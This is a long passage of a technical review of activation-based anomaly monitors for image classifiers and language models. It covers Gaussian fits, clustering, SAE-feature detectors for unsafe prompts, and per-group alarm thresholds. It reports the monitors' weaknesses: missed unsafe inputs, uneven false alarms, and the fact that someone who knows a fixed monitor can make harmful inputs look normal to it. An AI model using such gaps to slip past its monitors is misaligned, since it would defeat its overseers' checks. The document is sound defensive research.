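*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared the activations of image classifiers with fitted Gaussians. In SwinV2-B, whose final activation vectors have 1,024 entries, the vectors' lengths varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within classes and between them. The paper also used quantile plots, which plot the sorted values along one direction against those a Gaussian would produce, so that a match gives a straight line. SwinV2-B and DeiT3 had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, while ViT-augreg came close to the line.

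Many monitors also use one covariance matrix for all groups. To test whether classes share a covariance matrix, Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance along random directions differed from the shared value. The average squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared value by about half of that value. The average was 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for ViT-augreg.

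When the lengths vary this much, the anomaly score partly measures length. In SwinV2-B, long vectors got high scores and short ones got low scores, whether or not the image was unusual. Plain black images, which produce small activations, could therefore pass as normal.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians. This reduced the mismatch in variance from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3, and it improved detection consistently across 44 image models. The evidence doesn't cover language models. Dividing by length also removes information about strength from the score, as cosine similarity does, so a monitor that uses this remedy should check the length separately.

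There is a theory that seems to promise Gaussian groups. Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures*, studied images made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random Gaussian numbers into pictures. Their argument has three steps:

1. The layers of the GAN, and of the network that processes its images, are Lipschitz. This means that they can't increase the distance between two inputs by more than a fixed factor.
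2. A Lipschitz function of a Gaussian vector is "concentrated". Any single measurement of it that is itself Lipschitz, such as its length, rarely strays far from its average.
3. Take n independent vectors of this kind from several classes, each with p entries, and form the table of products between every pair of vectors. As n and p grow in proportion, the spectrum of this table approaches that of a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances.

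The result describes this table, which many classifiers depend on, not each vector. Suppose every entry of a vector is drawn uniformly from between −1.73 and 1.73. The entries have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the spectrum approaches the one for Gaussian entries. But about 8% of Gaussian entries fall outside that range, in the tails that a monitor depends on.

The theory also requires that the stretching factor doesn't grow with the size of the network. Seddik and colleagues found matching spectra for real photographs, even though the proof doesn't cover them. However, concentrated vectors should have nearly constant lengths within each class, and SwinV2-B's vectors don't, so some widely used networks seem to break the theory's conditions.

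### Is the covariance usable?

Even a perfectly Gaussian group requires enough examples to estimate its covariance matrix accurately. An engineer can check whether there were enough by comparing the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the vectors used in the fit with that of new vectors of the same kind. With 400 features, the fitted vectors average about 400. New vectors average about 500 if the fit used 2,000 vectors, and about 1,210 if it used 600. The squared distance normally has a standard deviation of only about 28, so ordinary new inputs would look like extreme anomalies in both cases.

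Chen and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their groups of SAE features. To stabilise the calculation, they added a small constant to every feature's variance before inverting each group's covariance matrix. The largest constant they tried, 0.1, worked best on most models. With 0.001, AUROC fell to between 0.56 and 0.81, depending on the model.

The mixture from Shafran and colleagues reduces the number of values to estimate. Each group has its own mean and 10 directions of variation, and all groups share one noise variance per coordinate. For vectors with 4,096 entries, each group has about 45,000 values, compared with 8.4 million for a mean and a full covariance matrix. Shafran and colleagues chose 10 as a practical compromise, so that number doesn't show how many directions a group needs.

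### Do a few coordinates dominate?

Large coordinates can determine which vectors look similar. Researchers commonly define a "massive activation" as an entry whose absolute value is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in its vector. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports finding them in 20 of 24 models from eight families, using 5,000 texts with about 19.5 million tokens. The values it lists for two of the 20, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5 27B, fall short of the required ratio, so the count may be slightly high.

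| Model | Largest entry listed | Median in the same vector | Meets the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | No |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | No |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | No |

Whether a model meets the definition is a poor predictor of how much trouble it will cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails to meet it because the other entries in the vector are also fairly large, but its largest entry is five times as large as that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which does meet it.

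The number of parameters also doesn't predict the peak across families. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that peaks grow with model size within the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. But Qwen3.5-9B's peak is far below that of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Chen, Tian and colleagues found peaks 14 to 23 times lower in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, than in ordinary models of similar size. However, gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model and has one of the largest peaks in the table. Peaks can also grow during training. Ling-mini's listed value rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

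The effect on a monitor depends on how the large entry varies between tokens. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* reports that in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 the massive activations appear in every token's vector. If such an entry always had the same value, it would cancel when one vector was subtracted from another and wouldn't affect distances. But if gpt-oss-20b's entry of 43,008 varied by 1%, the difference of 430 would add as much to the distance as the other 2,879 entries would together if each differed by 8. If an entry is massive for some tokens and ordinary for others, k-means will probably split the data into those two kinds of token.

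Besides measuring the share of variance in the largest coordinates, an engineer should repeat the clustering without those coordinates and compare the two sets of groups using the ARI. The check should use the layer the monitor will read, because the peaks change with depth. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, they jump in an early or middle layer and stay high, whereas in Gemma and Qwen3.5 they build up gradually.

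Activation scale still matters after switching to SAE features. Typical activation size differed by a factor of up to about 34 between Chen and colleagues' six models. Their detector for GPT-oss used an SAE with a sparsity penalty of 700, compared with 0.01 for four of the other models.

### Does each group need only a few directions?

A group that varies along fewer directions takes fewer examples to describe. Chen and colleagues measured the number of directions using principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variance they account for. They counted the components needed to account for 90% of the variance in three settings: all 16,384 SAE features on all safe inputs, the k features most often active across all safe inputs, and the k features most often active within each group.

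| Model | k | All features | k common features, all inputs | k features per group, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 400 | 72 | 51 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 400 | 43 | 41 | 20 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 50 | 78 | 18 | 17.5 |

Grouping accounts for only part of the drop from the first count to the last. For GPT-oss, choosing 50 common features reduces the count from 78 to 18 without any grouping, and grouping then reduces it only to 17.5. Choosing 50 features limits the count because they can never need more than 50 components, and they would need 45 if they all varied equally and independently. Chen and colleagues left Gemma out of this analysis because its 25 features would limit the result in the same way.

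Grouping seems to matter on the other two models. Choosing 400 common features accounts for 21 of the 50 components lost on Llama and only 2 of the 23 lost on Qwen3. The rest of the drop appears when Chen and colleagues analyze each group separately, using features chosen for that group. This breakdown is approximate because a group's 400 features aren't a subset of the 400 common ones. The medians for Ministral 8B (40.5) and Qwen2-1.5B (36) were also below both counts for all inputs.

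These counts are low partly because the SAE is sparse, and features that are nearly always off add little variance. In a typical group, only about 70 of the 400 common features on Llama, and about 54 on Qwen3, were active on more than half of the safe inputs, so the limit of 400 is not what makes the counts low.

Chen and colleagues don't report the most direct control, which would be to draw random sets of inputs as large as the groups, choose the 400 most active features in each set, and count the components again. They counted only groups with at least 2k members, or 800 when k is 400. A random set of that size should have nearly the same common features as the full data, so its count should be close to 51 on Llama and 41 on Qwen3.

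Small samples would lower those counts a little. If the data varied equally along 51 directions, for example, the true count would be 46, and a sample of 800 would give about 43. Sample size is therefore unlikely to explain a drop to 22 or 20. Cutting up a single Gaussian doesn't normally lower the count either. Suppose one axis has a variance of 9 and ten others have 0.1 each, so one component holds 90% of the variance. Cutting the cloud in half across the long axis raises the count from 1 to 7, because that axis now holds less of the total variance. The reduction on Llama and Qwen3 is probably real, though the control would be easy to run.

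These counts also apply only to SAE features. Chen and colleagues needed 78 components to capture 90% of the variance in SAE features from gpt-oss-20b, while 100 components captured only 77.84% of the variance in Okcu and colleagues' raw activations from the same model. The studies used different text and layers, but the gap is a reason not to assume that raw activations are as compact as SAE features.

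Other measures of dimension can be too high or too low. A popular measure is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It equals 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that it is highly biased in small samples. With 100 equally strong directions and 100 examples, it is about 50 rather than 100. This bias could make small groups look simpler than large ones just because they are smaller. Chun and colleagues give a corrected version that stays the same as the sample grows.

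Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio. If ten directions have a variance of 1 and noise adds a variance of 0.1 along each of 1,000 axes, the ratio rises from 10 to 550. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found both problems when measuring average activation vectors for tokens. To cancel out independent noise, it computes the averages separately on two halves of the contexts and uses the covariance between the halves.

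A low count doesn't make the remaining directions safe to ignore, because an anomaly may lie along one of them. Similarly, Olah says of continuous features that even when the first few components give a clear picture, the rest may look like noise but still be needed to distinguish nearby meanings.

### Checks to run before building the monitor

Some failures are easy to repair, for example by rescaling a coordinate or dividing vectors by their length. The failures in the last column are reasons to go back to a single monitor or try a different grouping.

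| Assumption | Test | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Separate clumps | Dip test on new vectors, along the line between neighbouring centroids; the same clustering on a single Gaussian with matching covariance | Most neighbouring groups have no gap between them, and the real data separate no better than the Gaussian |
| Gaussian groups | Vector lengths and quantile plots, compared with samples from the fitted Gaussian | Heavy tails remain after dividing by length, and the alarm relies on Gaussian probabilities |
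| Usable covariance | Average squared Mahalanobis distance for fitted and new vectors | New harmless vectors still score much higher after reducing the number of directions |
| No dominant coordinates | Share of variance in the largest coordinates; clustering with and without them | The groups disappear when one or two coordinates are removed or rescaled |
| Few directions per group | Components for 90% of the variance, compared with random sets of the same size and number of features | The groups need as many components as the random sets, and each has too few examples to estimate them |

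## Building one monitor per group of activation patterns

The first monitors of this kind were for image classifiers and grouped activation vectors by class label, with images of stop signs in one group and images of speed limit signs in another. Later designs split each class further by clustering. The newest monitors are for language models, which have no such labels, so all their groups come from clustering harmless text.

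### Stored on/off patterns

Cheng and colleagues built their 2018 monitor by running the training images through the trained network. For every image that the network classified correctly, they stored the on/off pattern of a late ReLU layer under the image's class. When the network later assigns a new image to a class, the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern isn't among those stored for that class.

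Each class has its own set of patterns because a pattern can be normal for one class and suspicious for another. If the network labels a scooter as a car, the scooter's pattern may be common among motorcycles but absent among cars. A monitor that pooled all classes' patterns would then accept it. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a pooled set, so their results don't measure how often this matters.

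Requiring an exact match would cause too many false alarms, so the monitor also accepts any pattern within a small Hamming distance, called the tolerance, of a stored one. With three neurons, a stored pattern of 001 and a tolerance of 1, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. The number of accepted patterns grows quickly with the number of neurons and the tolerance. With 21 neurons and a tolerance of 3, the monitor accepts 1,562 of about 2.1 million possible patterns for each stored one, including the stored pattern itself.

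Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two networks. In the first, which recognised handwritten digits, they monitored a layer of 40 neurons for all ten classes. In the second, which recognised traffic signs, they monitored only the stop-sign class, using a quarter of a layer's 84 neurons, chosen for their influence on that class's output. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

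| Network | Tolerance | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified | Mistakes caught, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 0.82% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 0.44% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 0.19% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 3.33% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 2.92% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 2.92% |
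| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 2.50% |

With no tolerance, about a third of the traffic-sign images fell outside the stored patterns, although the network misclassified only 3.27% of its validation images. Raising the tolerance to 3 removed 86% of the alarms, while the monitor missed only a quarter of the mistakes it had caught before. The evidence for this favorable trade-off may be thin, because the percentages would fit a test on as few as 240 images, in which case the number of mistakes caught fell from 8 to 6.

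Tolerance reduced the share of mistakes caught much more on the digits. The network made 119 mistakes on 10,000 images, and the monitor caught 82 of them with no tolerance, 44 with a tolerance of 1 and 19 with a tolerance of 2. No single tolerance suits both networks, and there may be none that suits every class of one network. Cheng and colleagues judged the tolerance on the same validation images that produced these figures, so new images could give more alarms.

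### Boxes around groups

On/off patterns discard the strength of each neuron's output, and they can take a lot of memory. When Henzinger and colleagues tried to store the patterns of an 84-neuron layer in 2019, they ran out of memory at 8 GB. Their own monitor records only the lowest and highest output of each neuron. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron, and storing the box takes the same amount of memory however many images were used to build it.

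One box per class can enclose a lot of empty space, so Henzinger and colleagues run k-means on the activation vectors of each class and draw a box around each group. A new image passes if its vector lies inside any box belonging to the predicted class.

Wu and colleagues give an example with two neurons and five activation vectors: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 on the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 on the second. If the clustering separates the first three vectors from the last two, there are two smaller boxes:

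- Box A runs from 0.1 to 0.2 on the first neuron and from 0.5 to 1.0 on the second.
- Box B runs from 0.6 to 1.0 on the first neuron and from 0.2 to 0.3 on the second.

A new vector at (0.6, 0.7) lies inside the large box, so a monitor with one box accepts it. Both small boxes reject it because 0.6 is above box A's upper limit of 0.2 on the first neuron and 0.7 is above box B's upper limit of 0.3 on the second. The small boxes have a combined area of 0.09, an eighth of the large box's 0.72, so they leave less room for an unusual input to pass.

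They also leave less room for normal inputs. A vector at (0.25, 0.7) is probably harmless because it is close to three of the training vectors, but it lies just outside box A, so it raises an alarm.

Splitting the data makes this kind of false alarm more common. Suppose a group has n members and a new vector comes from the same source. On any one neuron, the new value is equally likely to take each of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It lies outside the range only if it is the lowest or the highest, so the chance is 2/(n + 1). With 1,000 members and 84 independent neurons, a normal vector leaves the box on at least one neuron 15% of the time. After a split into five groups of 200, this rises to 57%. Real neurons are correlated, which lowers both numbers, but many groups would still cause too many false alarms in a network with few images per class.

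Henzinger and colleagues had this problem with traffic signs, where each class had fewer than 1,000 training images. They used fewer groups for this dataset and enlarged every box by 10%. In another experiment, they added the test images of the known classes to the boxes. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, but the monitor still detected nearly as many images from unknown classes as before. Most of the false alarms therefore came from boxes built from too little data.

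Unlike a Gaussian, a box needs no assumption about how the training values are distributed. But it has to enclose every one of them, as the review *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out, so a single strange training image can make it much larger.

More elaborate shapes didn't help much. Henzinger and colleagues tried "octagons", which add limits on every pair of neurons. Octagons in one layer caught fewer novel digits and raised more false alarms than boxes in four layers, and they took 121 seconds compared with 2 seconds for the boxes. Balls were too coarse because a ball has the same radius for every neuron, but the neurons' ranges differ.

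### How much the boxes gain from clustering

Wu and colleagues tested how the number of groups affects the alarms. They used a digit classifier with an accuracy of 99.24% and tested it on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing, which a good monitor should reject. They built 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and 12 settings of the clustering threshold τ.

With few groups, the monitors rarely raised false alarms on real digits but missed many of the clothing pictures. With smaller groups, they caught more of the clothing pictures, and in most cases false alarms barely increased until τ fell below 0.1. For four of the ten classes (3, 5, 6 and 9), however, changing τ made no difference to the output layer monitor's performance, so splitting those classes only added boxes.

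Wu and colleagues also drew boxes around the vectors of misclassified images. If a new vector lies in both kinds of box, the monitor reports "uncertain". A high number of uncertain results means either that the boxes are too large or that the network itself doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Using more groups can fix only the first problem. On the digits, smaller groups usually reduced the number of uncertain results to zero. However, some of those groups may have contained a single vector, and a box around one vector accepts only an exact copy.

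Digits and clothing are easy to tell apart. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, ran a harder test of three monitors on 79 datasets, covering new classes, noise, corrupted images, gradual shifts and images altered to fool the network. They used none of this data to build or tune the monitors. The three monitors were no more accurate than one that raised alarms at random. A well-tuned monitor may still work for one kind of fault, but an engineer shouldn't expect the figures from a digit test to carry over to a car's camera. *Monitizer* (2024), a tool with 19 monitors, 9 datasets and 15 networks, makes such comparisons easier by tuning each monitor to the user's goal and then evaluating it.

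### A detector fitted to safe text

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to six language models: Qwen2-1.5B, Ministral 8B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-oss-20B and Gemma 4 26B. They fitted the monitors only to safe examples, because a classifier trained on known attacks may miss new ones.

Each model had about 206,000 safe examples, with 80% used for fitting and 20% for testing. They included mathematics problems, programming tasks, general-knowledge questions, ordinary instructions, and harmless items from the three collections that also supplied the unsafe data. Correct refusals of attacks also counted as safe.

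Each model had about 314,000 unsafe examples in three categories. BeaverTails supplied requests for harmful content, ToxiGen supplied hateful language, and HarmBench supplied attacks generated by eight methods.

The simpler of their two detectors works as follows:

1. Let the model respond to each safe prompt and record one layer's activation vector at the last token of the response.
2. Use an SAE, trained on the same safe vectors, to turn each vector into 16,384 features.
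3. Sort the results into groups with k-means and store each group's centroid. The number of groups was 50, 100 or 200, depending on the model.
4. List the features that are most often active across all the safe examples. This list is the mask, and it has between 25 and 400 features. Every group uses the same one.
5. For a new input, find the nearest centroid using all the features. The anomaly score is the L1 distance to that centroid, counting only the features in the mask.

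Suppose there are four features and the mask contains the first three. Group A has its centroid at (4, 2, 0, 0) and group B at (0, 1, 5, 0). An input at (6, 2, 1, 7) is 7.3 from A and 10.1 from B, so the detector compares it with A. The differences on the first three features are 2, 0 and 1, which add up to a score of 3. The 7 doesn't count because the mask leaves out the last feature. Leaving out features that safe text rarely activates is useful if they are mostly noise, but the detector will miss a harmful input that differs only in one of them.

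Each group in this design has its own centroid, but all groups share the same mask and alarm threshold.

The other detector has more group-specific components. Chen and colleagues train a separate mask for each group that keeps as few features as possible while still allowing the SAE to rebuild the group's activation vectors. They then add a low-rank adapter, a small correction to the SAE's weights that applies only to that group. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the distance between the input's activation vector and the version rebuilt by its group's SAE.

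Reconstruction error differs from distance to a centroid. If all the vectors in a group are multiples of (1, 1), the group's SAE might learn to rebuild only vectors on that line. It would rebuild (3, 1) as (2, 2), an error of 1.4. It would rebuild (30, 30) perfectly, so an input of the usual kind but ten times the usual strength would pass, even though its vector is far from the centroid.

### What the groups add

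Chen and colleagues compared these detectors with a Gaussian mixture and with a single Mahalanobis distance for all the data, both fitted to the raw activations. The mixture is also a grouped method, since each of its 10 to 100 Gaussians has its own mean and variances. The table gives the AUROC for the five larger models, averaged over the three categories of unsafe input. On Qwen2-1.5B, every method fitted to safe data alone scored below 0.80.

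| Monitor | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-oss-20B | Gemma 4 26B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with a shared mask | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.856 | 0.904 |
| Groups with learned masks and adapters | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.903 |
| One Mahalanobis distance | 0.892 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.893 |

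The grouped methods average 0.010 to 0.016 higher in AUROC than the single Mahalanobis distance, and GPT-oss-20B accounts for nearly all of that lead. On the other four models, the single distance averages 0.905 and the grouped methods average between 0.898 and 0.907, so grouping gained almost nothing. On GPT-oss-20B, grouping raised AUROC by 0.057 to 0.082, a worthwhile gain, but an engineer could not have predicted from the results which model would benefit.

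The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of grouping, because the methods differ in other ways. The detectors with masks use SAE features, while the single distance uses raw activations and, unlike the mixture, accounts for correlations between coordinates. Running the shared-mask detector with one group and then with many would isolate the effect, but the smallest number of groups that Chen and colleagues tried was 10.

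No fixed number of groups matched the single Mahalanobis distance. Averaged over the five larger models, the shared-mask detector's AUROC was 0.882 with 10 groups, 0.890 with 50, 0.859 with 100 and 0.828 with 500. The detector reached 0.904 only because Chen and colleagues used AUROC to choose the number of groups and the mask size separately for each model. Calculating AUROC requires unsafe examples, so a team with only safe data would have to guess these settings.

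The adapters raised AUROC by 0.046 to 0.096 on four of the five larger models but lowered it by 0.101 on GPT-oss-20B, so Chen and colleagues switched them off for GPT-oss-20B and Qwen2-1.5B. With adapters on all five, the average would have been about 0.889 instead of 0.909.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the shared list with a separate frequency mask for each group, made up of the features most often active in that group, the mean AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. This is surprising, because safe inputs vary along fewer directions when each group has its own features. Apparently these features describe a group compactly but separate it less well from harmful inputs.

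The loss may occur because a group's own mask leaves out features that would be out of place in that group. Suppose a feature for addressing someone directly is common in conversations but almost absent from arithmetic. The shared mask would contain it, so a response in the arithmetic group that suddenly addresses the reader would get a higher score. The arithmetic group's own mask would leave the feature out. Nobody has tested this explanation. The experiment also reused the mask sizes and numbers of groups from the shared-mask detector, so better settings might recover some of the loss.

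Grouping does not help when the scoring method is poor. Context Vector Data Description, an older method, trains a small network to pull safe inputs towards several centres and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest centre. Its mean AUROC was 0.692 on raw activations and 0.806 on SAE features, both well below that of the single Mahalanobis distance.

The choice of layer and the length of SAE training had larger effects than the grouping. Against the HarmBench attacks, the shared-mask detector scored 0.956 when it read layer 25 of Llama 3 8B and 0.799 when it read layer 24, with a newly trained SAE for each layer. On Gemma, training the SAE for 20 passes through the data instead of 10 cut the AUROC over all three categories from 0.856 to 0.627. An engineer with limited time should choose the layer and the SAE before refining the groups.

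### A bound on the cost of more groups

Chen and colleagues also proved a result about how much data the shared-mask detector needs. It compares the detector fitted to n safe examples with an ideal version fitted to unlimited data, and it bounds the share of safe inputs on which the two disagree. If K groups have equal shares of the data and at most s of the masked features vary within any group, the part of the bound due to sampling grows roughly as

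√(Ks/n)

Going from 25 groups to 100 therefore doubles this part, unless the smaller groups also vary in fewer features. Doubling the number of features in the SAE barely changes it, because it depends on that number only through a logarithm. This is a good reason to use many thousands of features, provided that few of them vary within each group.

The proof treats the SAE as given and doesn't bound the errors that k-means makes in placing the groups. It also doesn't establish whether harmful inputs get high scores, which depends on the inputs themselves. Chen and colleagues state both limits.

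### Detection at a 5% false positive rate

AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that no operator would use. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of unsafe inputs that each monitor detects when 5% of safe inputs raise an alarm. The table covers the five larger models and adds a linear probe, a classifier that adds up the SAE features with learned weights. Unlike the other monitors, the probe was trained on labelled unsafe examples.

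| Monitor | Unsafe inputs caught, mean | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with a shared mask | 47.2% | 26.4% | 67.5% |
| Groups with learned masks and adapters | 61.5% | 45.0% | 71.9% |
| Gaussian mixture | 60.7% | 38.1% | 72.5% |
| One Mahalanobis distance | 47.7% | 40.9% | 64.1% |
| Linear probe with labels | 94.3% | 90.5% | 96.4% |

The best monitors that use no labels still miss more than a third of the unsafe inputs. The shared-mask detector beat the single Mahalanobis distance on AUROC but catches slightly fewer unsafe inputs. AUROC can be misleading. On Llama 3 8B, the shared-mask detector has its highest AUROC, 0.937, but catches only 45.7% of the unsafe inputs.

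The results in this table favor separate treatment more than the AUROCs do. The learned masks and adapters catch 14 percentage points more than the single distance, and the mixture catches 13 points more. GPT-oss-20B again contributes most to these leads, at about 30 points, but both methods also lead by more than 12 points on Ministral and Qwen3. On Gemma they match the single distance, and on Llama the adapters lead by 4 points while the mixture trails by 3.

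A false positive rate of 5% is high for a busy service. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs are harmful, the detector with adapters would catch about 62 of them and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 80 would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also catch fewer of the harmful inputs.

The probe's lead is large, and a team with labelled examples of the harms it cares about should use them. But the probe was trained on the kinds of harm it was tested on, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would detect kinds missing from its labels, which the other monitors are meant to catch. Chen and colleagues recommend using their detectors alongside supervised classifiers, not instead of them. They also acknowledge that someone who knows how a fixed monitor works can usually make harmful inputs look normal to it.

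### Following spectra over time

The detectors above read only the last token, so they ignore how activations change during a response. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses these changes, but without any groups. At each token the model writes, EigenTrack joins the activation vectors from several layers into one long vector and stacks the vectors for the most recent tokens in a table. It then computes the table's singular values and summarises them in 22 numbers.

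The 22 numbers include the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, the distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law and the entropy, −Σp log p, where p is each eigenvalue's share of the total. Entropy is low when one direction dominates. It is 0.69 for two eigenvalues with equal shares and 0.06 for shares of 99% and 1%. A small recurrent network then processes the 22 numbers step by step, retaining information from earlier steps, and estimates whether the response has gone wrong.

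Ettori and colleagues tested it on seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.94 for detecting hallucinations and 0.85 to 0.96 for detecting questions from an unfamiliar domain. Accuracy started near chance and rose sharply within the first few tokens, so an operator could stop a bad response early. A table of 25 to 50 tokens gave the best balance between accuracy and speed.

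These figures overlap with those for the grouped detectors, but they come from different tasks, and EigenTrack had labelled examples of both kinds of fault. Its labels are also a poor proxy for hallucinations, because the factual responses answered a question about a passage, while the hallucinated ones answered a question unrelated to it. A monitor could score well by detecting this mismatch, even if it couldn't recognise a false statement in an otherwise relevant answer. For the unfamiliar domain, EigenTrack had to separate legal questions from general ones. On LLaMa-7B it scored 0.924, while ODIN, an older method that had no labelled examples of unfamiliar questions, scored 0.921.

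EigenTrack therefore doesn't show that following activations over time can replace grouping. The two could also work together, since computer code and casual conversation may have different normal spectra, and separate reference values for each might reduce false alarms. Ettori and colleagues applied the same classifier to all inputs and didn't test this.

### Cost and storage per group

A box stores two numbers per neuron, so a group in an 84-neuron layer needs 168. Clustering the vectors from 60,000 digits took Henzinger and colleagues 159 seconds, and building the boxes took 8 seconds. Checking 10,000 new images in four layers took 2.1 seconds on a laptop, or about 0.2 milliseconds per image.

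For language models, storage depends more on what the monitor keeps for each group than on the number of groups. The table gives the approximate storage requirements for Llama 3 8B, calculated from the sizes of its activation vectors (4,096 entries) and its SAE (16,384 features).

| Monitor | Groups | Numbers per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 10 | 8,193 | 82,000 |
| Groups with a shared mask | 100 | 16,384 | 1.6 million |
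| Groups with learned masks and adapters | 100 | Up to 344,000 | Up to 34 million |
| One Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 8.4 million | 8.4 million |

The single Mahalanobis distance takes more space than two of the grouped monitors because it stores a covariance matrix. The masked detectors also need the SAE, which all the groups share. Its encoder, which turns activations into features, has about 67 million weights, and the detector with adapters also needs the decoder.

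Fitting takes little time once the activations are on disk. On one older graphics card, Chen and colleagues needed less than 5 minutes to train an SAE, about 10 minutes to fit the shared-mask detector, and about an hour to fit the detector with learned masks and adapters. Fitting the Mahalanobis distance and the mixture took between 5 and 20 minutes.

The shared-mask detector also takes little compute to run. Encoding one activation vector takes about 67 million multiplications, and comparing the result with 100 centroids takes another 1.6 million. Llama 3 8B needs about 8 billion for every token, so the check, which runs once per response, adds less than 1% of the compute for one token.

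Safe examples are scarcer. If one kind of harmless request made up one in 10,000 of the roughly 165,000 examples used for fitting, it would supply only 16 or 17 examples, too few to form a reliable group of its own.

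## Setting alarm thresholds group by group

The detectors that Chen and colleagues fitted to safe text compare each input with its own group but use one alarm threshold for all groups. A shared threshold can meet its target overall and still fail badly in one group. Suppose 95% of a service's harmless traffic falls in a group where 2% of inputs raise an alarm, and the other 5% in a group where 62% do. The overall false positive rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 62% = 5%, so an operator who checks only that number could miss the problem in the smaller group.

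Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama 3 8B when they set the threshold so that 5% of safe inputs raised an alarm. Of the 98 groups with at least ten safe inputs, 71 had no false alarms, while in 7 groups more than half of the safe inputs raised one. The groups with no false alarms are a problem too, because a harmful input can score higher than every safe input in its group and still not raise an alarm. False alarm rates differ this much because the groups' scores are on different scales. Within every model, the highest group median for safe inputs was roughly ten times the lowest.

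### One threshold per group

The remedy is to set each group's threshold from its own harmless examples, leaving out any used to fit the monitor. For n examples and a target rate α, sort their scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 examples and a target of 5%, k is 95. A new harmless input from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

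This reasoning is the basis of conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds by rank. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the guarantee depends little on how the monitor computes its scores. But it requires the examples and the new inputs to be exchangeable, which they are if they are independent draws from the same source.

If n is below 1/α − 1, position k doesn't exist, and the only way to keep the guarantee is never to raise an alarm. The minimum is 19 examples for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target.

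Those minimums are far too small in practice, because the guarantee holds only on average over the sets of examples an engineer might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how much the true false-alarm rate varies from one set to another. At a 5% target, its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 examples, 1.0 with 500 and 0.5 with 2,000. This is the same as the standard error from measuring a 5% rate on that many new examples, √(α(1 − α)/n) with α = 0.05. With 100 groups of 100 examples each, about five groups would have a true rate above 8.9% by chance.

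Chen and colleagues held out about 41,000 safe examples per model. Dividing them evenly among 100 groups would leave about 410 each. The standard error of each group's measured false alarm rate would then be 1.1 percentage points at a 5% target and 0.5 points at a 1% target, which is half the target.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies activation monitors for AI agents, applies a stricter standard, requiring 95% confidence that the true rate is below the target. If the threshold is the highest of n harmless scores, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% is 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 59, so a 5% target needs at least 59 harmless examples. A 10% target needs 29. One of the paper's test settings had only 23 independent harmless examples, too few for either target. The paper counts prompts written from the same template as one example, which is sensible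 for any group whose members resemble each other.

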